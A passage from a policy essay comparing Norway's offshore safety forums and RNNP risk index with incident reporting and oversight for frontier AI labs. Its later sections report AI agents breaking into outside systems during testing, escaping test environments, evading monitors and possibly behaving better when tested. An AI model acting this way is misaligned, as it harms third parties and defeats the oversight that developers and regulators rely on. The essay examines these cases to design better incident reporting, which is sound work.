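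Bodies like this can decline without anyone deciding to close them. The unions complain that Working Together for Safety was weak for a long time, and its members reorganised it in 2025 and early 2026. The business school that ran a joint course on the safety regulations ended the contract in May 2021, and the Regulatory Forum did not agree to revive the cooperation until September 2025. A working group was still preparing its recommendations in summer 2026. Goal-based rules are hard to follow without training, and a survey for the forum found that many companies, especially suppliers, taught them poorly.

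### Reviewing the whole system

The responsible ministry has appointed three groups since 2012 to review offshore safety more broadly than the forums can in their regular meetings. Ole Andreas Engen led the first, an expert group that examined the regulations and how the regulator supervised companies. It concluded in 2013 that the system was robust, worked well on the whole and should continue.

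The second group, with members from employers, unions and the authorities, reported in 2017, after the fall in oil prices. Several serious incidents had occurred, and many of Havtil's risk indicators had worsened. The group still considered the level of safety high, but it wanted a stronger and more visible regulator. Its report contributed to a 2018 white paper in which the government said the regulator might need to react more firmly and check more often that companies had corrected breaches. The Safety Forum followed up with reports on cooperation, learning from incidents, new technology and workers' exposure to chemicals and noise.

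In 2023 the consultancy Safetec found that the regulator had made the changes the white paper called for and that these changes had affected the industry. The Auditor General closed its own case the same year. A joint group can therefore lead to real changes, although the Auditor General's 2019 criticism had also pushed the regulator in this direction.

The third group reported on 5 June 2026. Geir Sverre Braut, a doctor and professor, led eight members from the employers' side, eight from the unions and two from Havtil. As in the 2017 group, most members came from the organisations that run the system. The group's support for the system is therefore weaker evidence than an outsider's would be, and its disagreements are more informative than its support.

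### What the 2026 group found

Most indicators in RNNP, Havtil's yearly measurement of risk, had improved since 2017, so the majority described safety in the petroleum industry as stable and high. SAFE and the union Fellesforbundet thought there was too much uncertainty to call it high, though they did not say it was low. They pointed to overdue maintenance, low staffing, poor records of chemical exposure, remote control and AI, and the ways these problems might combine.

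The dispute is partly about what "risk" means. Norwegian regulations define it as consequences with associated uncertainty, so the two unions can accept that the indicators are improving and still argue that nobody knows enough about the dangers those indicators may miss.

The maintenance figures were a clearer warning. The backlog of preventive maintenance, which keeps equipment from failing, had grown both offshore and at onshore plants, and the Safety Forum heard in March that the total had doubled in a year. On fixed offshore installations, the total amount of corrective maintenance, which repairs known faults, was also high and rising, but overdue safety-critical repairs fell between 2024 and 2025. Companies may therefore be putting off the less important jobs first. Havtil has started a three-year project on how maintenance and safety are connected, with a reference group from the Safety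 Forum. The unions already blame the delays on staff cuts and poor risk assessments, and say they warned about this ten years ago.

The group also found that Havtil now discovers fewer uncorrected breaches when it returns to a facility. The unions replied that the same problems keep turning up elsewhere in the same companies, and that Havtil had used nothing stronger than orders against those companies. In a 2025 survey, just under a third of offshore employees reported problems with how freely people could speak up.

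All the unions said that cooperation had become more fragile. They said companies focus too much on costs and challenge Havtil's decisions more often, and that union representatives have less time for their work. They also accused employers' associations of sometimes bypassing the forums and going straight to the ministry, which leaves out contractors' employees and seafarers. The group as a whole did not endorse the unions' impressions, but it agreed that trust needs looking after while companies reorganise. The engineers' union NITO, which had a member in the group, wrote in *New report* that both sides want to cooperate but disagree about how much has to change and what the consequences will be.

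The most unusual split concerned accident investigations. Since 2010 the ministry has been able to appoint an independent commission after a serious offshore accident, but it never has. Half the group, made up of Havtil and most of the unions, wanted to keep this arrangement and set clear rules for using it. The other half wanted the ministry to study the alternatives first. The shipowners' association and a group of maritime unions preferred a permanent role for Norway's accident investigation authority. They argued that Havtil writes regulations, gives consents and supervises the companies, so it may have to investigate the effects of its own decisions.

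### When security limits what the parties can share

The ministry had also asked the group how the growing concern about security affected cooperation. Explosions damaged the Nord Stream gas pipelines in the Baltic Sea in 2022, when Norway was becoming Europe's most important gas supplier. Equinor and Gassco, which operates Norway's gas pipelines, are now subject to the country's Security Act. People who handle classified information need clearance, so some participants in the forums know things they cannot tell the others.

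According to Energidepartementet's report, employees felt at first that companies and authorities were hiding too much. The parties have since agreed on the principle "share what you can and protect what you must", but not on exactly what it means in practice. Security is a regular item in the Safety Forum under a revised mandate, which members approved in September 2025 according to Havtil's *Møtereferat* (2025). The group wanted security to remain a regular item without taking time from ordinary safety matters.

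The unions worry that people will trust the system less if nobody explains why information is secret, and may follow safety measures less carefully if they do not understand the reasons for them. Very little research has examined whether this is happening, and the group asked for more. The problem would be greater in AI, where test results can reveal both trade secrets and ways to misuse a model.

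### Objections to the forums

The forums are slow. If the rules on accommodation ships change in 2027, the process will have taken at least two and a half years, and AI companies release several generations of models in that time. But some delays have other causes. The ministry also wanted a legal analysis of the ships, and the forum had only two weeks to comment on the yearly changes of 2026. Havtil can issue an order without consulting either forum, so it doesn't have to wait for everyone to agree. Waiting was probably the wrong choice in the case of workers' participation in AI.

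Critics can also argue that a regulator that meets the industry this often will come to share its views, which is known as regulatory capture. Havtil's members in the 2026 group joined the employers in calling safety stable and high, a judgement that also reflects well on Havtil. The usual reply is that the unions are there to object, and they did so in print. Havtil also sided with most of the unions against the employers on investigations, although it was defending its own role too. The forums publish their minutes, which makes private deals harder. Havtil still trusted Eni's assurances about the Goliat platform, so the forums are no substitute for inspections.

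Unions are a weaker check where they want the same thing as employers. Both depend on continued production, and the 2026 group supported the government's policy of developing the petroleum industry rather than phasing it out. They may still disagree about safety, because offshore workers can die in an accident, which gives their unions a strong reason to oppose cuts in maintenance or staffing. The unions have less reason to oppose production that is safe for the crew but harmful to others.

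The public has no seat of its own in either forum. Government agencies represent environmental and health interests in the Regulatory Forum, and anyone can respond to the public consultation, but no environmental organisation takes part in the discussions before it. Leaving the public out is easier to defend for offshore platforms, where workers bear much of the danger, than for AI.

### A different third party

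In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a way to address both capture and the public's absence. They also called it tripartism, but their three parties are the regulator, the company and a public interest group. They thought regulators often get better results by cooperating with companies than by punishing every breach. But cooperation requires repeated contact and freedom to make exceptions, which also make capture and corruption easier.

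Ayres and Braithwaite would therefore give the public interest group access to all the information the regulator has, a seat when the regulator and company negotiate, and the same right as the regulator to take the company to court. A company would gain little by winning over the regulator if the group could still sue. Other organisations should be able to compete for the group's place, so that a group that becomes too friendly with the company can lose it.

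In workplace safety, they thought a union could fill this role. Unions come close to it in Norway's forums, where they have a seat and receive much of the information, but they cannot enforce the regulations themselves if Havtil fails to act. Giving unions that power would make them a stronger check on Havtil, but it could also make companies much less willing to discuss their problems openly.

The proposal would give a seat and the right to sue to a public interest group that nobody elects and whose donors may have narrower interests than the public. A group that opposes the industry altogether could sue to block reasonable agreements. Letting groups compete for the seat helps only if someone independent chooses between them.

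### How the EU wrote its Code of Practice

The drafting of the EU's Code of Practice is the closest thing AI has had to a Regulatory Forum. Nearly 1,000 people joined the process when it began in September 2024, including representatives of AI companies, other businesses, civil society and universities. Independent experts led four working groups and wrote the text. They published three drafts for comment before the final version appeared in July 2025, about two months after the legal deadline.

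| | Norway's Regulatory Forum | Drafting of the EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | Permanent since 1986 | September 2024 to July 2025 |
| **Who writes the text** | The regulator | Independent experts |
| **Employees** | Unions have seats | No seats set aside for AI labs' staff |
| **Civil society** | Public consultation only | Takes part in the drafting |

The EU process was far more open to the public than Norway's. But model developers also had separate workshops with the experts, and in 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that this gave the developers privileged access. The EU process had so many participants that most could do little more than send in comments. Norway's forum is small enough for a real discussion, and its members meet again a few months later, when they can ask what happened to their proposals.

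The EU has since created more permanent bodies. The AI Office chairs a taskforce where companies that have signed the Code discuss how to apply it. The AI Act also provides for an advisory forum that must meet at least twice a year, with a balanced membership from industry, civil society and universities. It advises on the whole Act, so frontier models are only part of its work. Neither body guarantees a place to people who work at the labs.

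### Who would sit in an AI forum

Nobody seems to have published a proposal to copy Norway's forums for frontier AI. The employers' seats would be the easiest to fill. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, but it does not represent every important developer. There are few enough frontier labs that each could have its own seat instead. Norway's oil industry is also concentrated. It had 14 operating companies in 2024, and Equinor accounts for about 70% of production.

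Finding people to speak for staff is harder, because unions are weak or absent at the leading labs. Even if the union drive at Google DeepMind succeeds, it will cover only one company's employees in one country. A law could instead require each large lab to let its staff elect safety delegates, who would choose some of the delegates to sit on the forum. Management should have no part in choosing them. Contractors who test models or prepare training data should also be able to vote, since Norway's experience suggests that contractors are easily left out. The delegates would need legal protection for what they say in the forum, which SB 53 does not clearly give them.

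Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal shows why employees could not also represent the public. Consumer organisations, civil liberties groups and independent safety researchers could compete for a few public seats with fixed terms. Organisations that test models know the most about the technology, but many depend on the labs for access, so they should not hold all of these seats. The government would have to pay for the work, because otherwise only groups with wealthy donors could afford to do it properly.

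The chair should be a regulator that can act on what it hears. In Europe, that is the AI Office. California's attorney general can sue a company but does not run a technical inspectorate, and companies may say little to an office that acts mainly through lawsuits. New York's new oversight office would be a better chair once the state's law takes effect.

The forum could discuss draft rules, common weaknesses in safety tests and problems that several labs have met. It would not need to approve each model, and the regulator would handle urgent cases itself. From the start, the members would need a secrecy agreement that provided for security clearance for some employee and public representatives and required labs to give written reasons for withholding anything. Otherwise, the companies and the regulator would soon be discussing the most serious risks without the other members.

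The AI Office could start with the taskforce it already chairs, by adding elected employees and public representatives to the companies around the table.

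## Collecting and sharing data on accidents and near misses

Norway's forums work better when employers, unions and Havtil agree on the facts. Oil companies must report accidents and near misses to Havtil, which combines the reports with other data in RNNP, its yearly risk measurement. AI labs must report incidents too, but the American laws mostly require a report only after someone has been hurt. No regulator has yet published figures that let people compare one lab or year with another.

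### From a phone call to a training exercise

An offshore operator must phone Havtil immediately after an event that kills or seriously injures someone, causes acute pollution, or weakens safety systems enough to threaten the facility. Havtil's Management Regulations extend this duty to events that could easily have had such results. An operator may therefore have to report a heavy pipe that falls onto an empty deck, because someone could have been standing there. The operator confirms the call in writing. For less serious events, a written notice on the next working day is enough.

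The threshold for reporting injuries is lower. According to slides that Havtil (2026) showed the Safety Forum, companies must report any accident that leads to death, serious injury, absence from work or medical treatment.

The company must also find out why an event happened, and it must investigate events that recur or could have had severe consequences. Havtil investigates some of the most serious events itself. It publishes its reports, naming the company and describing the causes and breaches it found, so other companies can check whether they have the same problems.

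Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), who work for Havtil, report that companies change their maintenance and procedures after an investigation and turn the incident into scenarios for emergency drills. Havtil also studies many investigations together, along with survey answers and interviews, to find causes that a single case would not reveal. One such study traced some gas leaks to poorly designed controls and displays in the process plant. Havtil shares these findings with operators, contractors and suppliers, then asks about them in audits.

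Analysts sort each gas leak by how it began. Havtil's *Metoderapport Utviklingstrekk 2025 norsk sokkel*, which explains RNNP's methods, lists six origins: gradual wear, a hidden mistake during earlier work, a mistake that causes a leak at once, a process disturbance, a design weakness, and an external impact such as a dropped load. The remedy depends on the origin, because inspectors can catch corrosion in time but are unlikely to catch a design weakness that nobody knows about.

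Lootz and colleagues argue that this learning has contributed significantly to the fall in risk. That is plausible, but they do not separate its effect from the effects of better equipment or changes in the work. Companies can also fail to learn from reports they have read or even written, as Equinor did before the *Songa Endurance* incident.

### Why Norway began to measure risk

According to Havtil (2026), RNNP began in 1999 because nobody was sure how the petroleum industry's major restructuring in the late 1990s had affected safety. The number of incidents that could have led to a major accident did rise between 1996 and 2000.

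The industry usually measured safety by how often injuries kept people off work. That rate is a poor indicator of major accident risk, since a platform can have few injuries and still have gas valves that do not close. One purpose of RNNP was therefore to give employers, unions and the regulator a shared picture of the trend in risk. The pilot project gathered data for 2000, and Havtil and its predecessor have published results every year since.

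### Which events count

Havtil starts with a list of "defined situations of hazard and accident". It chose situations that companies should be able to observe and record reliably, and that together should cover every known way an accident, other than an ordinary work accident, could kill people.

Ten of these types feed the indicator for major accidents:

- leaks of oil or gas that do not ignite, leaks that do ignite, loss of control over a well, and other fires
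- ships on a collision course, drifting objects, and collisions with vessels serving the field
- damage to the structure or loss of position, leaks from risers and pipelines, and serious damage to them

Most leaks count only above a set size, which is 0.1 kilograms per second for gas and oil leaks from the process plant. Other types have no such limit. The method report includes a sample entry from October 2010, when the *Halten Bank*, a ship sailing at 7 knots, was heading into the safety zone around the Gullfaks C platform. Nothing happened, but the entry records how much time the crew had left. They spotted the ship 26 minutes before its closest approach and made radio contact 17 minutes before.

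Havtil takes some of the data from its own records and the rest from the companies, and checks them against its incident register. When the industry adopted a new classification of well incidents in 2013, Havtil had all earlier well incidents reassessed so that the data remained comparable from year to year.

### How the index works

A count alone would treat a small leak like a blowout. Havtil therefore weights each event by the number of deaths it would lead to on average, which gives the formula

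R = Σᵢ Σⱼ Nᵢⱼ × vᵢⱼ

where N is the number of events of type *i* on facilities of type *j*, and v is the expected number of deaths per event. There are five types of facility, including fixed platforms, mobile rigs and platforms that normally have no crew.

The weights come mainly from the companies' own risk analyses. For an event such as a gas leak, an analyst considers whether the gas ignites, whether the shutdown system works, and whether people escape. The analyst multiplies the probability of each combination of outcomes by the number of deaths it would cause, then adds up the results to get the expected number of deaths. Havtil last updated most of the weights in 2020, using 23 risk analyses from the previous decade. On a fixed platform, a well incident in the mildest class has a weight of 0.0015, or 1.5 expected deaths per thousand such incidents, while a leak from a riser has a weight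 of 0.29. The most serious well incidents receive individual weights.

More work normally means more incidents, so Havtil divides R by the number of hours worked, H. It then sets the result for 2005 at 100:

Index for year *t* = 100 × (Rₜ / Hₜ) ÷ (R₂₀₀₅ / H₂₀₀₅)

The following example uses invented numbers throughout.

| | Weight | Base year | Later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small gas leaks** | 0.01 | 10 | 4 |
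| **Minor well incidents** | 0.001 | 20 | 15 |
| **Serious well incidents** | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Hours worked** | | 40 million | 50 million |

In the base year, R is 10 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.001 = 0.12, or 0.003 per million hours. In the later year, it is 0.04 + 0.015 + 0.2 = 0.255, or 0.0051 per million hours. The index rises from 100 to 170, even though the number of events fell from 30 to 20 and hours worked rose. Without the one serious incident, the index would have been 37.

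Because single events can move the index this much, Havtil puts more emphasis on a three-year average. If the index in the example had been 37 in each of the two preceding years, the average would be 81.

Havtil also tests whether a change in the number of events could be due to chance. The method report gives an example of four years with 6, 4, 8 and 6 events, an average of 6. If the underlying danger has not changed, there is about a 90% chance that the next year will have between 2 and 11 events. A year with 9 events, 50% above the average, could therefore still be due to chance, while 12 would count as a significant increase. The test assumes that events occur independently at a steady rate (a Poisson distribution). Havtil uses it to decide where to look more closely, not as a limit on acceptable risk.

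### How solid the weights are

The weights are less exact than they look. In the risk analyses of 18 facilities, the expected deaths per collision with a vessel serving the field ranged from about 0.001 to 24.9. Many analyses assumed that a platform could absorb an impact of only 14 megajoules, but a detailed calculation in 2019 for one steel platform with that rating showed that it could absorb 60. Havtil concluded that some of the analyses were too pessimistic. It used the median, 0.36, for the worst kind of collision and set the weights for milder collisions at fixed fractions of that.

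Structural damage was even harder to weight, because most risk analyses do not cover it well. Havtil's specialists instead used accidents worldwide and adjusted for Norwegian conditions, so the weight rests partly on judgement. It is one of the most important weights, because this kind of failure capsized the *Alexander L. Kielland*.

These problems distort the index's level more than its trend. If a weight is twice as high as it should be every year, the index can still show whether things are improving, unless the mix of events changes a lot. Havtil accordingly warns in its slides for the Safety Forum that the index does not express risk as such. A fall in the index suggests that companies have become better at managing the things that affect risk.

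### Testing valves and asking workers

RNNP also tracks how often safety equipment fails in tests. Companies report how many tests they run on items such as gas detectors, fire pumps and shutdown valves, and how many of those tests fail. Havtil calculates two failure rates from these reports. The total rate divides all failures by all tests, while the mean rate averages the failure rates of the individual facilities.

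In another invented example, one platform has 1 failure in 1,000 tests and another has 5 in 100. The total failure rate is 6 in 1,100, or about 0.5%, which would meet an industry norm of 1%, but the mean of the two platforms' rates is about 2.5%, which would not. The total rate hides the bad platform because the good one runs far more tests. However, a chance result on a platform with few tests can distort the mean, so Havtil publishes both figures. It also shows results for individual facilities under letter codes.

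Every other year, Havtil surveys everyone who is offshore during a six-week period. The questionnaire has 39 statements about safety, such as whether people feel pressure not to report incidents that could spoil the statistics. It also covers the accidents they fear, their working conditions and their health. In 2025, 6,349 people answered, about 26% of the workforce measured by hours. That share is low, but the mix of respondents has stayed much the same between surveys, so changes over time are more reliable than the results of any single year. Contractors' employees are slightly under-represented.

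### Who checks the numbers

Havtil is responsible for the results, and consultants from Safetec do part of the work. A group of specialists from oil companies, research institutes and consultancies reviews the methods and conclusions. The Safety Forum also comments and recommends further work.

A joint group has also advised Havtil since 2009. Havtil's *Hovedrapport 2025 Utviklingstrekk norsk sokkel* (2026) lists the group's members as two employers' associations and four unions. They advise on what to measure next and whether the existing measures still serve their purpose, and they encourage workers to answer the survey. Involving both sides is probably as valuable as any of the statistical methods, because neither can easily dismiss figures it helped to design. In the 2026 working group, for example, SAFE and Fellesforbundet disputed what the figures meant for safety but not the figures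 themselves.

### The results for 2025

Nobody died in an accident offshore in 2025, although one worker was killed at the onshore plant at Mongstad. There were 32 near misses that could have become major accidents, the same number as in 2024:

| Type of event | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| **Well-control incidents** | 15 |
| **Damage to structures and maritime systems** | 6 |
| **Oil or gas leaks of more than 0.1 kg per second** | 5 |
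| **Ships on a collision course** | 3 |
| **Collisions with vessels serving the field** | 3 |

Havtil gives the total as 34 in a news article on the results. The difference may be two pipeline leaks outside the platforms' safety zones.

All five leaks were in the smallest category, and 14 of the 15 well-control incidents were in the mildest. In the other incident, on the drilling rig *Deepsea Bollsta*, water mixed with gas gushed up through the drill floor while the crew were cutting, and the gas quickly spread to several parts of the rig. The overall index still fell slightly from 2024. The yearly number of near misses has dropped from a peak of 120 in 2002 to between 30 and 40, but it has hardly changed since 2013.

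There were 23 serious injuries, or 0.53 per million hours worked, which is within the normal range for the past decade. Among safety equipment, fire and gas detectors did well, but mean failure rates were above the industry's norms for the valves that release gas from equipment in an emergency, the valves that start the fire-water sprays, and the shutdown valves on risers. The three-year average failure rate for closing riser valves has been above the 1% norm every year since 2011.

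In the survey, answers to 13 of the 39 statements about safety were better than in 2023, and answers to 25 showed no significant change. Answers to only one got worse, with fewer people agreeing that crews always go through risky operations carefully before starting them. Workers also feared helicopter accidents more often than before.

### What RNNP can miss

Major accidents are too rare to test whether the index predicts them. No facility off Norway has had one, by RNNP's definition, since 1990. The ten types of event in the index have caused one death since 1985, when a wave smashed windows on the rig *COSL Innovator* in 2015. Havtil therefore has to assume that fewer small incidents mean a lower chance of a large one. That assumption is reasonable for gas leaks, since a large fire normally begins with a leak, but less certain for a combination of failures that nobody has seen before.

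Companies or workers may also leave an incident unreported or make it sound less serious. In the 2025 survey, 28.4% of offshore respondents gave an unfavorable answer when asked whether reports of accidents and dangerous situations are often "embellished". The survey didn't measure how many reports are wrong. The problem probably affects minor injuries and small incidents more, because large leaks set off detectors and many people notice them.

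Some harm falls outside the categories. RNNP's main helicopter indicator covers flights that came close to a fatal accident, and it recorded none in 2025. It would not count the passengers who got tinnitus from the AW189, however many there were. The survey's health questions, which are asked only every second year, might pick up those cases.

Lootz and colleagues make the broader criticism that treating a count of precursors (the smaller events that come before an accident) as a measure of risk assumes relatively stable and well-known processes. That assumption fails for new technology, and for AI more than most, because companies have not reported, investigated and studied enough AI incidents to know what the precursors are. Lootz and colleagues criticize a simplified reading of RNNP, not RNNP itself, and Havtil also warns in its main report that past incidents are not a direct measure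 of risk.

### What AI labs have to report

| | Norway, offshore | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers a report** | Serious harm, or an event that could easily have caused it | Mainly death, injury or catastrophic harm | Much the same as California | Serious harm to people, property, the environment, infrastructure or fundamental rights |
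| **Who receives it** | Havtil | Office of Emergency Services | The new oversight office | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| **Deadline** | Immediately, by phone | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **What the public sees** | Investigation reports and RNNP | Anonymous yearly summary from 2027 | Yearly report from the office | No general duty to publish |

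SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve harm: injury or death after someone steals or tampers with a model, injury or death after a developer loses control of one, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The largest developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law.

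The EU's Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines by the type of harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A company must provide updates on an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets in the information they receive.

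Illinois now also has a law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with California's and New York's as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

SB 53 faced its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. The law did not cover the incident, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Nobody had been injured, and breaking into another company does not count as deceiving the developer. A broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required reports of some incidents that only increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, told Pho that leaving cases like the Hugging Face hack out of SB 53 was a mistake. OpenAI,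 which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The EU's list of harms fits a break-in better, but the Hugging Face incident involved an unreleased model, and the Act's duties mainly concern models on the market. The Norwegian rule would leave much less doubt about whether the incident was reportable, because it covers any event that could easily have done serious harm, even if the equipment is not in commercial use.

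### What came out in 2026

Most public knowledge of AI near misses has come from the companies, testers and journalists. According to *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI published two technical reports on the attack at the end of August.

OpenAI's first disclosure had already prompted Anthropic to search its own records. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that Anthropic went through more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. The break-ins happened between April and July, in misconfigured test environments.

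In August OpenAI disclosed a similar case, which its testing partner Irregular had discovered. The test involved an invented company with the same name as a real website. The models had internet access by mistake, and broke into the real site. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) also covers an incident at Britain's AI Security Institute, where an agent left material on the software site GitHub and interacted with its users. The Institute helped GitHub clean up and notify those users.

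These cases are a good argument for sharing data. Different organisations made much the same mistake, and Anthropic found its own cases only after a competitor had publicly disclosed what happened there. A standing duty to report near misses could have prompted Anthropic to search earlier, if someone had noticed the first case.

In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had behaved in ways that outside evaluators would find problematic, according to unnamed sources quoted in *Scoop*, an Axios report (Mills, 2026). The incidents included models escaping from test environments, hijacking websites and trying to avoid monitoring. OpenAI's agents had also leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website.

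The total of tens of thousands is alarming but hard to interpret. It mixes successful attempts with failed ones and real use with tests, including some in which the company was trying to make a model misbehave. Most of the incidents were not known to have harmed anyone. The design of a test also matters. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape in 1.5% of runs in one experiment, but the company had designed the task so that escaping was the only way to solve it. As Mills points out, labs do hundreds of thousands of test runs, so even a low rate produces a large number of incidents.

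Outsiders also keep public lists. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a monitor. Its entry on Anthropic's cases, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), has a summary written by AI. The AI Incident Database collects news reports and official documents under numbered entries. Both are useful for finding cases, but they cannot measure a trend because they depend on what becomes public. A year with more news coverage would look more dangerous.

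### Sharing among the labs

The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, announced in March 2025 that all its members, by then including Amazon and Meta, had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models and their safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model, and capabilities that could cause serious harm.

Sharing under the agreement can be faster than a public system, since a lab can warn its competitors about an attack without telling the attackers. But the agreement is voluntary and covers only members. It gives regulators, employees and the public no right to see what the labs exchange, so outsiders can't judge whether the labs share embarrassing cases. In Norway, companies also learn from one another, but Havtil and the unions see the same data.

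### What aviation does differently

People who write about AI incidents often cite aviation's confidential reporting system. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach about six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

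The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the body that could take away their licences, so the following year NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all use the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts read each report, call the sender if they need more detail, then remove anything that could identify the person. They send urgent warnings to those who can fix the problem and put many of the reports in a public database.

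People have a good reason to take part. The FAA cannot use the reports for enforcement, except in cases of crimes or accidents. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension even if the FAA learns of it in another way, provided their record has been clean for the past five years.

Direct reporting would let an engineer at an AI lab describe a mistake in a test environment without first persuading the company to disclose it. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers or violations, but many useful reports would concern neither. A neutral body would have to receive the reports, and the law would have to protect engineers from their employer as well as from the state, since they have more to fear from being fired than from losing a licence.

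Confidential reports cannot replace RNNP, however. They are voluntary, so a rise in their number may mean more danger or just more willingness to report. They are good at revealing problems nobody was looking for, but RNNP is better at showing whether a known problem is growing. Airlines have both kinds of information, because they must also report accidents and serious incidents.

### An RNNP for AI labs

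Havtil's two criteria are a starting point: the events should cover the known routes to disaster, and labs should be able to record them reliably. A first list might look like this.

| Event | What would count | Main problem with the data |
|---|---|---|
| **Escape from a test** | A model reaches a real outside system without permission | Labs may find cases only by searching old records |
| **Evading oversight** | A model disables or deceives a monitor during real work | A successful attempt may raise no alarm |
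| **Theft of a model** | Someone copies its protected weights, the numbers that make it work | Companies and governments may keep it secret |
| **Dangerous help** | Safeguards fail and a user gets substantial help with, say, a biological weapon | The lab rarely learns what the user did next |
| **Harm by an agent in use** | An agent leaks data or damages a system | The customer may notice before the lab does |

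The index's weights are its weakest point. Nobody can say how many deaths to expect from one escape, because there are no tested risk analyses to supply the figure and no history of disasters to compare it with. An index built on guesses would look scientific but mainly reflect the opinions of whoever chose the weights.

RNNP has a better method, which it uses for helicopter incidents. Since 2009 a group of experts has sorted the most serious ones by whether none, one, or two or more barriers still stood between the incident and a fatal accident, rather than giving them a weight in deaths. Experts could do the same for AI. If a model tries to leave a test environment but the network blocks it and a monitor raises the alarm, at least two safeguards have worked. If it gets out and only an alert employee stops it before it enters another company's systems, one was left. The Hugging Face break-in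 would go in the worst class for unauthorised access, since the agents succeeded. The experts would not have to make up a number of deaths, but they would have to agree on which harm they were counting barriers against.

**The denominator** could be the number of test runs, which are easy to count. Anthropic's review gives a rate of about two confirmed break-ins per 100,000 runs. But a lab could lower such a rate by adding thousands of easy runs in which nothing can go wrong, and runs can last from a minute to a day. Hours of agent activity would be closer to working hours. The index should separate ordinary use from tests meant to provoke bad behaviour, and agents with access to the internet or company systems from those without.

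An AI index would have to show both the rate of incidents and their total number, because even a good rate could mislead. Dividing incidents by working hours makes sense offshore because it shows the danger to each worker. But the public is exposed to the total number of AI incidents, however many hours the agents work. In a hypothetical example, a lab reduces serious incidents from 10 to 2 per million agent-hours while use grows from 1 million to 20 million hours. The rate falls by 80%, but the number of incidents rises from 10 to 40.

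Incidents at AI labs are also easier to miss than gas leaks. Gas detectors on a platform work all the time, whereas a lab may discover an incident only if someone reads the records. A lab that searches harder will find more incidents and so look less safe. A regulator could reduce this problem by drawing a random sample of runs from each lab every year and having reviewers examine every lab's sample in the same way.

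Tests of safeguards would be the easiest part to copy. Labs could report how often a monitor misses planted examples of bad behaviour, how often a command to stop an agent works, and how often hired testers get past the safeguards. Publishing the average of the labs' failure rates alongside the overall rate across all tests would prevent a large, careful lab's results from masking a poor lab's. Unlike a valve, though, a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual, so the results could be too favourable.

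A staff survey would cost little and could start at once. It could ask whether employees feel pressure to play down incidents, whether release dates take priority over safety and whether they know how to report a problem. The organisers would have to leave out results for small teams, where colleagues could guess who gave which answers.

In Norway, the regulator collects the data itself, has specialists check them, and consults employers and employees before publishing. California's Office of Emergency Services will receive reports, but it is an emergency agency, not a technical inspectorate. The EU's AI Office is better placed to do this work, although it would need the right to see reports of near misses as well as serious harm. No lab has elected employee representatives who could fill the role that unions play in Norway.

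### Secrets, competitors and attackers

Incident reports can reveal what an unreleased model can do, which is among a lab's most valuable secrets. Norway's letter codes work because there are dozens of platforms, but they would do little to hide the identities of so few frontier labs, since readers could often guess which was which. If only two labs reported, each could subtract its own figures from the total and learn the other's. Broad categories and a delay before publication would reduce the damage, but would also make the figures less useful.

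Competition law complicates direct exchanges between labs. In the United States and the EU, rivals risk breaking it if they share commercially sensitive information such as prices or release plans. A warning about a flaw in a safeguard is unlikely to be illegal, but a detailed account of an incident may also reveal when a new model is due and how good it is, so company lawyers will tend to be cautious. An agreement between labs to delay their releases after an incident would be riskier still. Labs avoid much of this problem if each reports separately to a regulator, as oil companies report to Havtil, and the regulator decides what the others need to know.

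The most serious objection is that a report can help attackers. Unlike a description of a leaking valve, a description of how someone got past a model's safeguards can serve as instructions for a criminal. Software companies face the same problem, and they usually first tell the people who can fix a flaw, then publish the details once a fix is available. AI labs could follow this practice for many flaws. It fails when there is no complete fix, and executives and researchers quoted by Mills had limited confidence that companies could prevent all problematic behaviour. In such cases the regulator could publish the type of event, its general cause and the number of safeguards left, but keep the method secret.

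## What the accident record shows about the Norwegian model

By Havtil's count, no offshore facility in Norway has had a major accident since 1990. It is hard to say how much of that record comes from the safety model, because Norway is also rich, its offshore workers are well trained, and oil companies everywhere have better equipment than in 1980. Comparisons with Britain and the United States suggest that European waters were safer for workers than American ones, but they cannot show which part of the Norwegian model helped, if any did. The best statistical evidence on worker participation comes from American coal mines, where strong unions seem to have saved lives.

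### Piper Alpha and the British safety case

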